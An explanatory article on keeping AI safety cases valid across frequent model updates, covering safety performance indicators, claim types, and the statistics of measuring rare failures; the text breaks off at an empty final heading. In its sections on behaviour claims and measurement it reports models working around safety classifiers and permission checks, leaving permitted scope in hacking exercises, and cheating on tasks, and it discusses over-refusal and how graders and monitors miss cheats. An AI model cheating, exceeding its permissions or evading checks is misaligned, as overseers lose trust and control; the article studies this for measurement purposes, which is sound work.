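# Safety performance indicators and change-impact analysis for frequently updated AI models

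## Safety claims, evidence and model versions

Safety performance indicators and change-impact analysis are two ways of keeping a safety assessment valid as the system changes. An indicator is a measured quantity tied to a safety claim, and the claim comes into doubt if the quantity crosses a set threshold. Change-impact analysis identifies which claims and evidence a given change puts in doubt. Both start from a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), they now also appear in the safety policies of leading AI developers and in the International AI Safety Report. However, AI developers change their models every few weeks, and sometimes every few days, far more often than they can repeat a full assessment.

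### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as having three parts. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, for instance that a model cannot carry out a harmful task. *Evidence* is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as test results or simulation data. An *argument* is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

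The argument linking evidence to a safety claim is easy to overlook. Suppose a model fails every task in a test of laboratory planning. That result shows only that the model failed those tasks. To conclude that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, someone has to argue that the real tasks are at least as hard as the test, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out whatever ability the model has. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence, so a real safety case branches into a tree of claims and sub-claims.

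Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that the case must state the objectives the system has to meet and the scope within which the argument holds. They treat a system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. In their sketch of a case for a large language model, the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The scope includes an allowance for improvement after release, with one part for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software and another for further training. Once the allowance is used up, the developer must write a new safety case. This is a sensible expiry rule for growing capability, but it would not catch an edit to the instructions that makes the model refuse less often.

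The value of safety cases is disputed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that critics accuse them of giving false assurance, although most practitioners think they are effective. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. They also say they do not know how to specify the top-level claim or quantify confidence in the arguments. Even an incomplete safety case is useful when a system changes, though, because it records which evidence is meant to support which claim.

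### Why older industries could leave a safety case alone

Assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. They suited systems that rarely changed. Engineers worked to precise specifications, the same inputs produced the same outputs, and methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, helped engineers search for hazards. Lee and colleagues explain that once engineers had validated such a system, its safety case stayed largely the same until the next design change or certification cycle. They contrast AI with aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification.

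Some industries revise a safety case throughout a system's life, but they do so after changes that the engineers planned and whose parts they understand. AI developers, by contrast, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions and tools it is given. The organisation responsible for the safety case may not even control the model. If a company builds a product on another firm's language model, the supplier may change the model without notice.

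If a system changes between March and June, a test result from March is still a true record of the system tested, but the argument that it also describes the system running in June no longer holds. Lee and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that such changes invalidate static evidence.

### What a version is

It follows that a safety case has to say exactly which system it is about. A *version* is one fixed combination of five things:

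- the model weights, which are the numbers that training sets;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message;
- the tools the model can call, such as a web browser or a code runner;
- the safeguards around it, such as classifiers that screen requests and replies;
- the serving software that runs it, with its settings.

A change to any of the five makes a new version, even if the product keeps its name and the developer does not notice the change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on two of its settings, and mistakenly shortened it on a third, Extended, as well. It corrected the error on 4 February. For those 25 days, people who chose Extended were using a version that OpenAI had not meant to release. Nothing suggests that safety suffered,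 but any test of Extended from before 10 January had been run on a different version from the one in use.

Parts of a product other than the model's weights can greatly affect its safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. For one test, Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and counted the replies that did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% with no system prompt and 99.53% with a near-final draft of the system prompt for Anthropic's consumer app. The rate of harmful replies therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, about a factor of eleven, with the same weights. (Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the replies it marked as harmful also discouraged drug use.) A claim that at most 2% of these requests draw a harmful reply would be true only with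 the system prompt.

The choice of version also determines whether the new model looks worse than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which scored 96.94% without a system prompt and 99.54% with one. The new model is more than two percentage points worse without the prompt, but the two models are indistinguishable with it.

Published scores do not always make clear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model with older ones, but OpenAI cautions that the older models' scores may come from later versions than those it tested for their launch scores. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a health benchmark, 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the test.

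### Three kinds of claim

Claims about dangerous uses of AI mostly fall into three kinds, and each depends on different parts of a version.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the usual definition of an *inability* claim, which is that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. Testers of such a claim want to test the model without safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability. Anthropic therefore used an earlier snapshot of the model, with the harmlessness safeguards removed, for several of its biology scores. This is good practice, but the evidence then comes from a version nobody will release, so the safety case must also show that the snapshot represents the finished model. Anthropic calls the snapshot it gave to its expert testers representative, but later training could make that claim false.

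The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but this is ceasing to hold for the most capable models. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it treats the model as if it can and relies on safeguards.

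A *safeguard* claim states that a protective measure blocks the harm, regardless of what the model could do without it. Such a claim is weakest on coverage, because a filter protects only the places where it runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a coverage gap on platforms where contractors gave feedback on the company's models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered those platforms. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed that month from "very low" to "low".

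Safeguard and inability claims can also depend on each other. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion resembles an inability claim, but it holds only if the classifiers catch these requests, because Fable 5.1 answers any they miss.

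The third kind, a *behaviour* claim, is that the model does not tend to do the harm, although it could and perhaps nothing would stop it. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because this result is a comparison, it cannot by itself support a limit on how often Astra misbehaves. Anthropic reports a figure that is closer to a limit. Its internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The figure excludes anything the monitoring missed, and it is a rate per completion, so the rate per task could be higher because one long task may contain many completions.

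### An assistant with three claims

A hypothetical assistant illustrates the three kinds. It answers questions and also works as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks for a user. Its developer has assessed version 1 and released it with a safety case that contains three claims.

| Claim | Kind | What it states | Evidence from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inability | The assistant cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon | Capability tests and expert judgement |
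| B | Safeguard | At most 2% of the harmful cyber requests in a fixed set get through | 1% got through |
| C | Behaviour | The assistant takes unauthorised actions in at most 0.2% of agent tasks | It did so in 0.1% of tasks |

Claim A implies that this assistant is some way behind the strongest models of 2026. Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 shows that a developer may no longer be willing to make the claim for those models. Claims B and C have close counterparts in practice. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models against a fixed set of adversarial prompts, some of them about cybersecurity, but it switches off the production safeguards and so measures the model's own refusals. For both B and C, the measured rate is half of what the claim allows. The difference between the measured and allowed rates, called the *safety margin*, is one percentage point for claim B and a tenth of a percentage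 point for claim C.

The developer then builds version 2 by training the model further on programming and writing a longer system prompt. The tools, classifiers and serving software stay the same. The 1% and 0.1% figures remain true of version 1, but nobody has yet measured version 2. The developer did not intend to teach the model any biology or make it less obedient, but that is not evidence that neither happened. Both the weights and the prompt have changed, and the Fable 5.1 figures show that a prompt alone can change a refusal rate.

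For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reviewed the numbered claims in its August 2026 risk report and judged that most needed no update. It found the evidence for two sub-claims somewhat weaker, partly because the new model had been used less inside the company than its predecessor had been at the time of the report. A new version starts with a shorter record of use, so the evidence for its safety can be weaker even if it is just as safe.

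### How often the question comes up

OpenAI's release notes list ten changes to the models in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex between 10 January and 18 March 2026, or about one a week. Four were new models, two were updates to existing models, one was an edit to a system prompt, and three were changes to thinking times, including the repair of the Extended setting. Only the four new models would look like new products to a user. In autumn 2026, LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* listed 32 releases by OpenAI over the previous 180 days, 18 by Google and 16 by Anthropic, though it appears to count every variant separately.

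Some of the evidence in a safety case takes too long to gather again for every model update. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to test them, and Anthropic's biology assessment needed panels of experts. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, for models that do not advance the frontier.

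A developer who cannot write a new safety case for each version needs to know which indicators it can measure well enough to update the existing case automatically, without a person reviewing each new number. It also needs a way to tell whether a change, such as the one between versions 1 and 2 of the assistant, has invalidated a claim that used to hold.

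## What makes a number a safety performance indicator

The most exact definition of a safety performance indicator comes from work on self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use indicators, but it first described them so broadly that engineers could apply the term to metrics with little bearing on safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed narrowing the definition to "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim", where the claim is part of a safety case. The indicator supports the claim if the metric is on the right side of the threshold, while a metric on the wrong side, called a *violation*, means the claim is false. New United Nations rules for automated driving similarly require manufacturers to keep monitoring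 and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road (UN News, 2026).

### The parts of the definition

A *metric* is a value such as collisions per million kilometres or significant defects per thousand lines of code. The *evidence* requirement means that someone must have measured the value. Suppose a developer has two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests and, assuming that they fail independently, calculates that together they miss 1%. The developer cannot use the 1% in an indicator until someone has run both filters on the same requests and counted how many both miss.

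The *threshold* turns the metric into a true-or-false result. Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera that misses 1% of the objects it should detect. Whether that is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors catch, so the threshold has to come from the safety argument.

*Exposure* is the amount of operation over which incidents are counted. Koopman and Kane point out that if a safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not show that the case is wrong, because it may be the one allowed. Engineers have to look at the whole fleet's record. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, make exposure an explicit part of an indicator. For a self-taxiing aircraft, they allow at most one overrun off the side of the runway per million taxi operations. If a tenth of these operations take place in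 particular conditions, such as poor visibility on a wet runway, they set the limit for those conditions at one in 100,000. However, that uses the entire allowance, so the overall limit holds only if the other nine-tenths of operations produce no overruns.

The last part is the *claim*. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a violation falsifies the claim, but the claim can also be false without a violation, because no indicator catches every way a claim can fail. Saying that a violation falsifies the claim is too strong when the exposure is small, because a few unlucky runs can push a rate over its threshold, so it is better to treat a violation as putting the claim in doubt.

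It is less clear how much a long period without violations should count in a claim's favour. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) raises confidence in a claim after each period without violations and cuts it immediately when a violation occurs. Raising confidence this way is reasonable only if the monitoring would have caught most violations.

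### Performance figures, benchmarks and risk estimates

Koopman and Kane use the term "key performance indicator" for metrics that do not meet their definition of a safety performance indicator. How smoothly a car takes corners matters to passengers and might correlate with the crash rate, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

A benchmark score usually lacks both a threshold and a claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for how well it quantified its thresholds, because the framework lists categories of benchmark as leading indicators without naming the benchmarks or the scores that would be too high. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer ask a panel of experts which hacking tasks a model would have to complete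 to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would become the benchmark, so a high score would indicate that the model could increase the risk by about that much.

A risk estimate usually gives the probability and severity of a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that other industries commonly compare such estimates with a limit on risk, whereas some AI companies compare a model's capabilities with a limit on capability. Campos and colleagues connect the two with an invented example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, its developer must reach a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that such links are still hard to establish. A computer can rerun Cybench for every new version of a model, but the risk estimate is much harder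 to update automatically because it also depends on judgements about attackers and their victims.

In that example, crossing the 60% threshold does not by itself make the model unsafe. Campos and colleagues pair each *key risk indicator*, such as the Cybench score, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well a protective measure works. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own threshold. Under the same rule, the developer in the running example could still release the assistant if claim A failed, provided it had a sufficiently strong safeguard claim about biology.

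### Leading and lagging indicators

*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, and *leading* indicators warn of future harm. The chemical industry arranges them in four tiers. The chemical examples below come from the *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), published by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American engineering body. The AI counterparts are illustrations.

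| Tier | In a chemical plant | For an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A death, or a fire costing at least $100,000 | Serious harm that the assistant helped to cause |
| 2 | A lesser injury, or a fire costing $2,500 to $100,000 | Minor harm, such as deleted files that the user could restore |
| 3 | A near miss, such as a pressure relief valve having to open | An unauthorised action that a permission check blocked |
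| 4 | The state of working routines, as audits and inspections find it | The share of prompt changes that went live untested |

The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is loose. CCPS treats Tier 2 events as lagging, but also as early warnings of Tier 1 events. Bellamy and Sol (2012), in *A literature review on safety performance indicators*, remark that every indicator is in effect lagging, since someone has to observe an event before counting it.

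UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. For claim A, that would mean waiting for a biological attack to learn that the claim was false. But a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts the harm, and the chemical industry's record on this is mixed. Bellamy and Sol cite a 2005 study by the Energy Institute, a professional body, which concluded that near misses were not very good at predicting major accidents. UL 4600 therefore recommends that developers compare what their leading indicators predicted with what later happened, and recalibrate the indicators.

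### Choosing a good indicator

Bellamy and Sol drew up 30 criteria for safety performance indicators, based on their review for RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. The most important is that the indicator is linked, usually causally, to the risk. Before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP judged the safety of its processes mainly by injury rates. It ignored its count of leaks and spills, which was much more closely linked to explosions and had been rising for several years.

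An indicator should also have an action attached, so people know in advance what to do when it crosses its threshold. It must have enough measurements to show a trend, and nobody should be able to manipulate the result. A fixed set of test requests is especially vulnerable to manipulation because a developer can train a model on them, even by accident. Bellamy and Sol add that an indicator that always meets its target should prompt a search for new ones. For example, if every version refuses every request in a test, the test can no longer show which version is safer.

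CCPS also asks for repeatability, meaning that two trained people who measure the same event get the same result. This matters for AI because developers often use one model to grade another's replies. Replacing the grader can change the measured rate even if the model being graded has not changed.

These criteria rest mostly on experience. Bellamy and Sol quote a 2007 review by Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory that found suggestions but no concrete evidence that using indicators makes systems safer.

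### Why indicators should watch assumptions too

A safety case can be wrong well before any harm occurs, because it relies on assumptions about how people use the system and how well its parts work. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) gives examples from cars. A design may allow for losing one network packet in a million while the car loses one in ten. A car with two redundant computers may run all day without trouble even though one of them crashes every ten minutes. If the safety calculation assumed one crash a year, that computer is failing about 50,000 times as often as expected. Both computers will then fail together much sooner than planned.

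Koopman also recommends measuring how often a fail-safe has to act and how often it works. If engineers assume it works 99% of the time but it works only 90%, it fails ten times as often as they expected.

For an AI assistant, the important assumptions include who uses it, which tools it has and whether the safeguards cover all of its traffic. The assumption about coverage failed when Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters. A count of unscreened replies, with a threshold of zero, could have revealed the gap. The count would have to start from the model's servers, since a filter keeps no record of traffic that bypasses it.

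### Indicators for claims A, B and C

The table gives the hypothetical assistant one indicator for each claim and one for an assumption behind it. The developer chose the numbers of tasks and requests. The thresholds for B and C are the limits in the claims, but sampling error is a good reason to set them lower.

| What it watches | Metric | Threshold and exposure | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
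| Claim A | Biology tasks solved with the safeguards off, from a set that experts consider too hard for an unaided novice | At most 10 of 100 tasks, for each new version | Withdraw claim A and release only with a safeguard claim for biology |
| Assumption behind A | Tools that users have but the biology test lacked | None, at each change of tools | Repeat the test with the new tool |
| Claim B | Harmful cyber requests that get through the complete product | At most 20 of the 1,000 in the fixed set, for each new version | Hold back the release |
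| Assumption behind B | Replies that no classifier screened | None in a day's traffic | Close the gap and search the unscreened replies for harm |
| Claim C | Agent tasks in which a reviewer confirmed an unauthorised action | At most 20 in 10,000 consecutive tasks on one version | Restrict the agent's permissions and investigate |
| Assumption behind C | Agent tasks that use a combination of tools absent from the tests | At most 5% of a week's tasks | Test those combinations |

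At version 1's measured rates, the counts for claims B and C would both be 10, half of what the thresholds allow.

The indicator for claim A is the weakest. Experts had to decide that solving more than 10 tasks would be a warning sign, because no one can directly count "meaningful help" for a novice. A model that solves 11 might still be of little use to a novice, so crossing this threshold puts claim A in doubt without proving it false.

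The indicator for claim C specifies a single version because an earlier version's results could otherwise hide a new version's higher failure rate. Suppose the last 10,000 tasks consist of 8,000 on version 1 and 2,000 on version 2. Version 1 took unauthorised actions in 8 of its tasks (0.1%) and version 2 in 10 (0.5%). The total of 18 is within the limit, although version 2's rate is two and a half times what claim C allows. UL 4600 guards against this by requiring developers to record which configuration their indicator data came from.

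Well-chosen indicators alone are not enough to keep a safety case valid. In the argument Ratiu and colleagues set out, the developer must also define enough indicators, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond adequately. They then look for ways each part of this argument could fail. For example, a response might come too late, or the safety case might be too large for indicators to cover.

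To catch such failures, Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-indicators*, which monitor the indicators themselves. If the assistant caused real harm while all six indicators in the table stayed within their limits, the developer would know that the set was incomplete. If an indicator crossed its threshold again after a fix, the developer would know that the fix had not worked. They present this as initial work and have not yet validated it.

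### Hard cases

A model's refusal rate is the share of requests that it declines. The rate over all traffic cannot support any of the three claims, because it rises both when users send more harmful requests and when the model starts refusing harmless ones. The rate on the fixed set of harmful cyber requests is a sound basis for an indicator, but not for claim A, because a model can refuse a task that it is able to do. A model that refuses everything satisfies claim B but is useless, so the developer also needs to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests. That is an ordinary performance figure unless a safety claim depends on it, as one might if the assistant is supposed to tell people what to do after an overdose.

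Some hallucination rates also fall when a model declines more questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, calculates the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that answered 5 questions in 100 correctly, got 1 wrong and declined 94 would have a rate of 1 in 95, or about 1%. That would support a claim that the model seldom guesses, but not that people can rely on it for answers.

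A count of reported jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, depends on how many people are looking for them. Suppose testers find 40 in 2,000 hours of work, and 60 in 6,000 hours the following quarter. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per 100 hours. Similarly, CCPS reports that a rise in near-miss reports at chemical plants is at first a good sign, because it means staff have become more alert. Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbroken interactions per month, but that figure would rise with traffic even if the safeguards worked equally well. Dividing by hours of testing or by the number of requests solves part of the problem, although testers also differ in skill. If the claim is that no jailbreak of a certain kind exists, a single confirmed report disproves it, regardless of the amount of testing or use.

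OpenAI published a measured hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to help users compare models, but the rate set no limit that Astra had to meet. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies of the launch post that the rate was 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform.

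No safety claim depended on the number, so no safety case had to change. If a company had built a medical product on Astra and claimed a hallucination rate of at most 3% on the same test, its claim would have gone from false at lunchtime to true by the evening without any change to the model.

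## How precisely safety indicators can be measured

*Random error* in an indicator comes from chance differences in which runs a developer observes, and it shrinks as the number of runs grows. *Instrument error* comes from a faulty test, as with Astra's first hallucination rate or a grader that marks harmless replies as harmful, and adding runs does not reduce it. Both must be small compared with the safety margin, which for claim C is only the gap between a measured rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.2%.

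### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer observes n runs and none of them fails. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the outcome of another. If the true failure rate is p, each run goes well with probability 1 − p, and the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

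(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A record of 3,000 runs without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a developer would see no failures in 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time.

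By the same rule, testing cannot confirm the strictest safety limits. The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe to one in ten million. Confirming that by observation alone would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

A run of 1,500 tasks without an unauthorised action would be enough to support claim C, but at version 1's rate of 0.1%, the chance of such a run is about 22%. The developer therefore has to count failures and calculate a range for the true rate. Version 1's 10 failures in 10,000 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The whole interval is below 0.2%, so the evidence supports claim C, though only narrowly.

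The indicator's threshold of 20 failures in 10,000 tasks does not allow for random error. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.2% would require 12 or fewer failures. The table compares the two thresholds.

| True rate | Chance of more than 20 failures | Chance of more than 12 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 44% | 96% |
| 0.3% | 96% | Over 99% |

A threshold of 20 flags a version whose rate has doubled to the limit less than half the time, while a threshold of 12 fails a fifth of versions that are exactly as safe as version 1. Only observing more tasks avoids this trade-off. With 30,000 tasks, the developer could set the threshold at 46, and a version as safe as version 1 would exceed it less than 1% of the time.

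### Detecting a doubling

Comparing two versions takes even more runs, because both measurements contain random error. A developer has to choose two probabilities in advance. The *significance level* is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and *power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. For a 5% level, counting differences in either direction, and 80% power, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

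n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 runs per version.

| Old rate | New rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,400 |
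| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,800 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

The number of runs needed to detect a doubling of the failure rate is roughly 23.5 divided by the old rate, so a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many runs. With 10,000 tasks per version, the developer would have only about a 45% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1%. A result of "no significant difference" would then be weak evidence that version 2 is as safe as version 1, which is why non-inferiority tests require the developer to rule out a worsening. If the developer checks the comparison every day, it needs a sequential test, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

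### Repeated runs of the same scenario

All these figures assume independent runs, but developers often run an agent many times through a few scenarios. A model that cheats once in a scenario will probably cheat in it again. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes an example from a cheating benchmark built by Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. In a hacking exercise that the Beam model could solve honestly, it stayed within its permitted scope in all 5 runs. When leaving that scope was the only way to finish the exercise, the model left it in 4 of 5 runs.

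Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With k scenarios and m runs of each, the data carry about as much information as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If a developer runs 25 scenarios 40 times each and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth 1,000/20.5, or about 49. Five runs of each scenario would already have been worth 42, and an unlimited number would be worth only 50. A developer who can afford 1,000 runs would learn far more from running 1,000 different scenarios once.

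A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. Reflection AI reports Beam's results on eight scenarios, which imply a correlation of roughly 0.4, though eight is too few for a precise estimate. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, also found large differences between families of tasks, with agents taking the shortcut in 82.5% of runs in one family and 16.3% in another.

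The adjustment applies when the scenarios represent a wider range of work. Claim B is about a fixed set of 1,000 requests, so the only random error in its indicator comes from variation in the model's replies to them. Claim C is about agent tasks in general, and ordinary traffic can also be clustered. For example, if one company sends the assistant the same job 3,000 times in a week, those tasks may all go wrong together.

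Precision matters for published indicators such as the reward-hacking score in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest of the 20 models, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

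The tracker's front page gives these scores without run counts or margins of error. In Beam's results, seven of the eight scenarios had 5 runs and the other had 44. Five runs in each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so Astra's 0.8% would be a single cheat. Not every model can have been tested this way, because all scores would then be multiples of 0.8%, and 1.1% and 4.1% are not. But if the total was near 125, the ranking at the top is uncertain. One cheat in 125 independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4%. If Astra and Fable 5.2 cheated equally often, chance would produce a gap at least as large as one cheat against five about 21% of the time.

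The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could be. If the data are equivalent to about 42 independent runs, each score would have a margin of error of around 15 percentage points. Running all the models on the same scenarios reduces this problem somewhat, because a tempting scenario then raises every model's score.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate should be very close to 0%, since agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. This is a sensible target, but 25 scenarios are too few to show that a model has reached it. Even if a model never cheated in 1,000 runs, a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario would leave an upper bound of about 6% on its cheating rate. An average can also hide where the failures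 are. A model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average rate of 0.8%.

### Errors made by automated graders

When one AI model grades another, the grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless runs it passes. When failures are rare, specificity matters far more than sensitivity.

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity checks 100,000 runs with a true failure rate of 0.5%, it flags 450 of the 500 real failures. It also flags 1% of the 99,500 harmless runs, or 995. The measured failure rate is therefore 1,445 in 100,000, or about 1.4%, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false. If the grader's specificity then falls to 98%, perhaps because its supplier has updated it, the false flags double and the measured rate rises to 2.4%, even though the model under test has not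 changed.

A developer who knows both properties of the grader can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first case this gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89, which is 0.5%. The correction works only with up-to-date values. If specificity fell to 98% and the developer kept using 99%, the formula would give 1.6%, more than three times the true rate.

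Specificity is also hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless transcripts and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. The true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a measured rate of 1.4%, the rate corrected for false positives could be from zero to 1.1%, so a claim that the rate is at most 0.2% could be true or badly wrong.

False flags also make versions harder to compare, even if the grader stays the same. A doubling of the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would appear as a rise from 1.09% to 1.18%. A developer would need about 222,000 runs per version to detect it, instead of 23,500.

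A better approach is to have a person review every flagged run, as the indicator for claim C requires. In 10,000 tasks at a true rate of 0.1%, this grader would flag about 109 runs, of which 9 would be real failures. Reading 109 transcripts is feasible and removes the false flags. Failures that the grader missed would still go uncounted, so a true rate of 0.2% would produce about 18 confirmed failures instead of 20. This lowers the highest count that would show with 95% confidence that claim C is true from 12 to 10. If version 1's 10 failures were found this way, they only just support claim C.

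Published checks of graders seldom report the figures that the formula needs. Reflection AI had three people label each of 600 replies by whether the model answered or refused, and its AI grader matched the majority label 91.5% of the time. That level of agreement is adequate for measuring Beam's refusal rate on harmful requests, which is 88.9%, but it would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 0.1%, because the grader disagreed with the majority label on 8.5% of replies. The agreement figure also does not separate missed failures from false alarms. The three people sometimes disagreed with each other, so their majority label is an imperfect standard.

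In long agent transcripts, the evidence of a failure may be tiny. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) assembled 169 AI research agent transcripts containing cheats. The median transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. A grader can easily miss that command. The researchers had inserted the cheats in 128 of the transcripts, so a grader's sensitivity on this set may not carry over to real use.

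Measurement works better in simpler settings. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked AI graders of programming tasks against human reviewers and against tests hidden from the agent. The graders were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little.

Some benchmarks are designed to avoid false flags. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks and records each time an agent uses one. Every flag is therefore genuine, but the benchmark misses cheating that does not involve a planted loophole, so its rates are lower bounds. If it catches the same share of cheating in the old and new versions of a model, a doubling of the measured rate still means that cheating has doubled. The share may differ, however, if the new version is better at finding loopholes that were not planted.

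### Prompts, settings and effort

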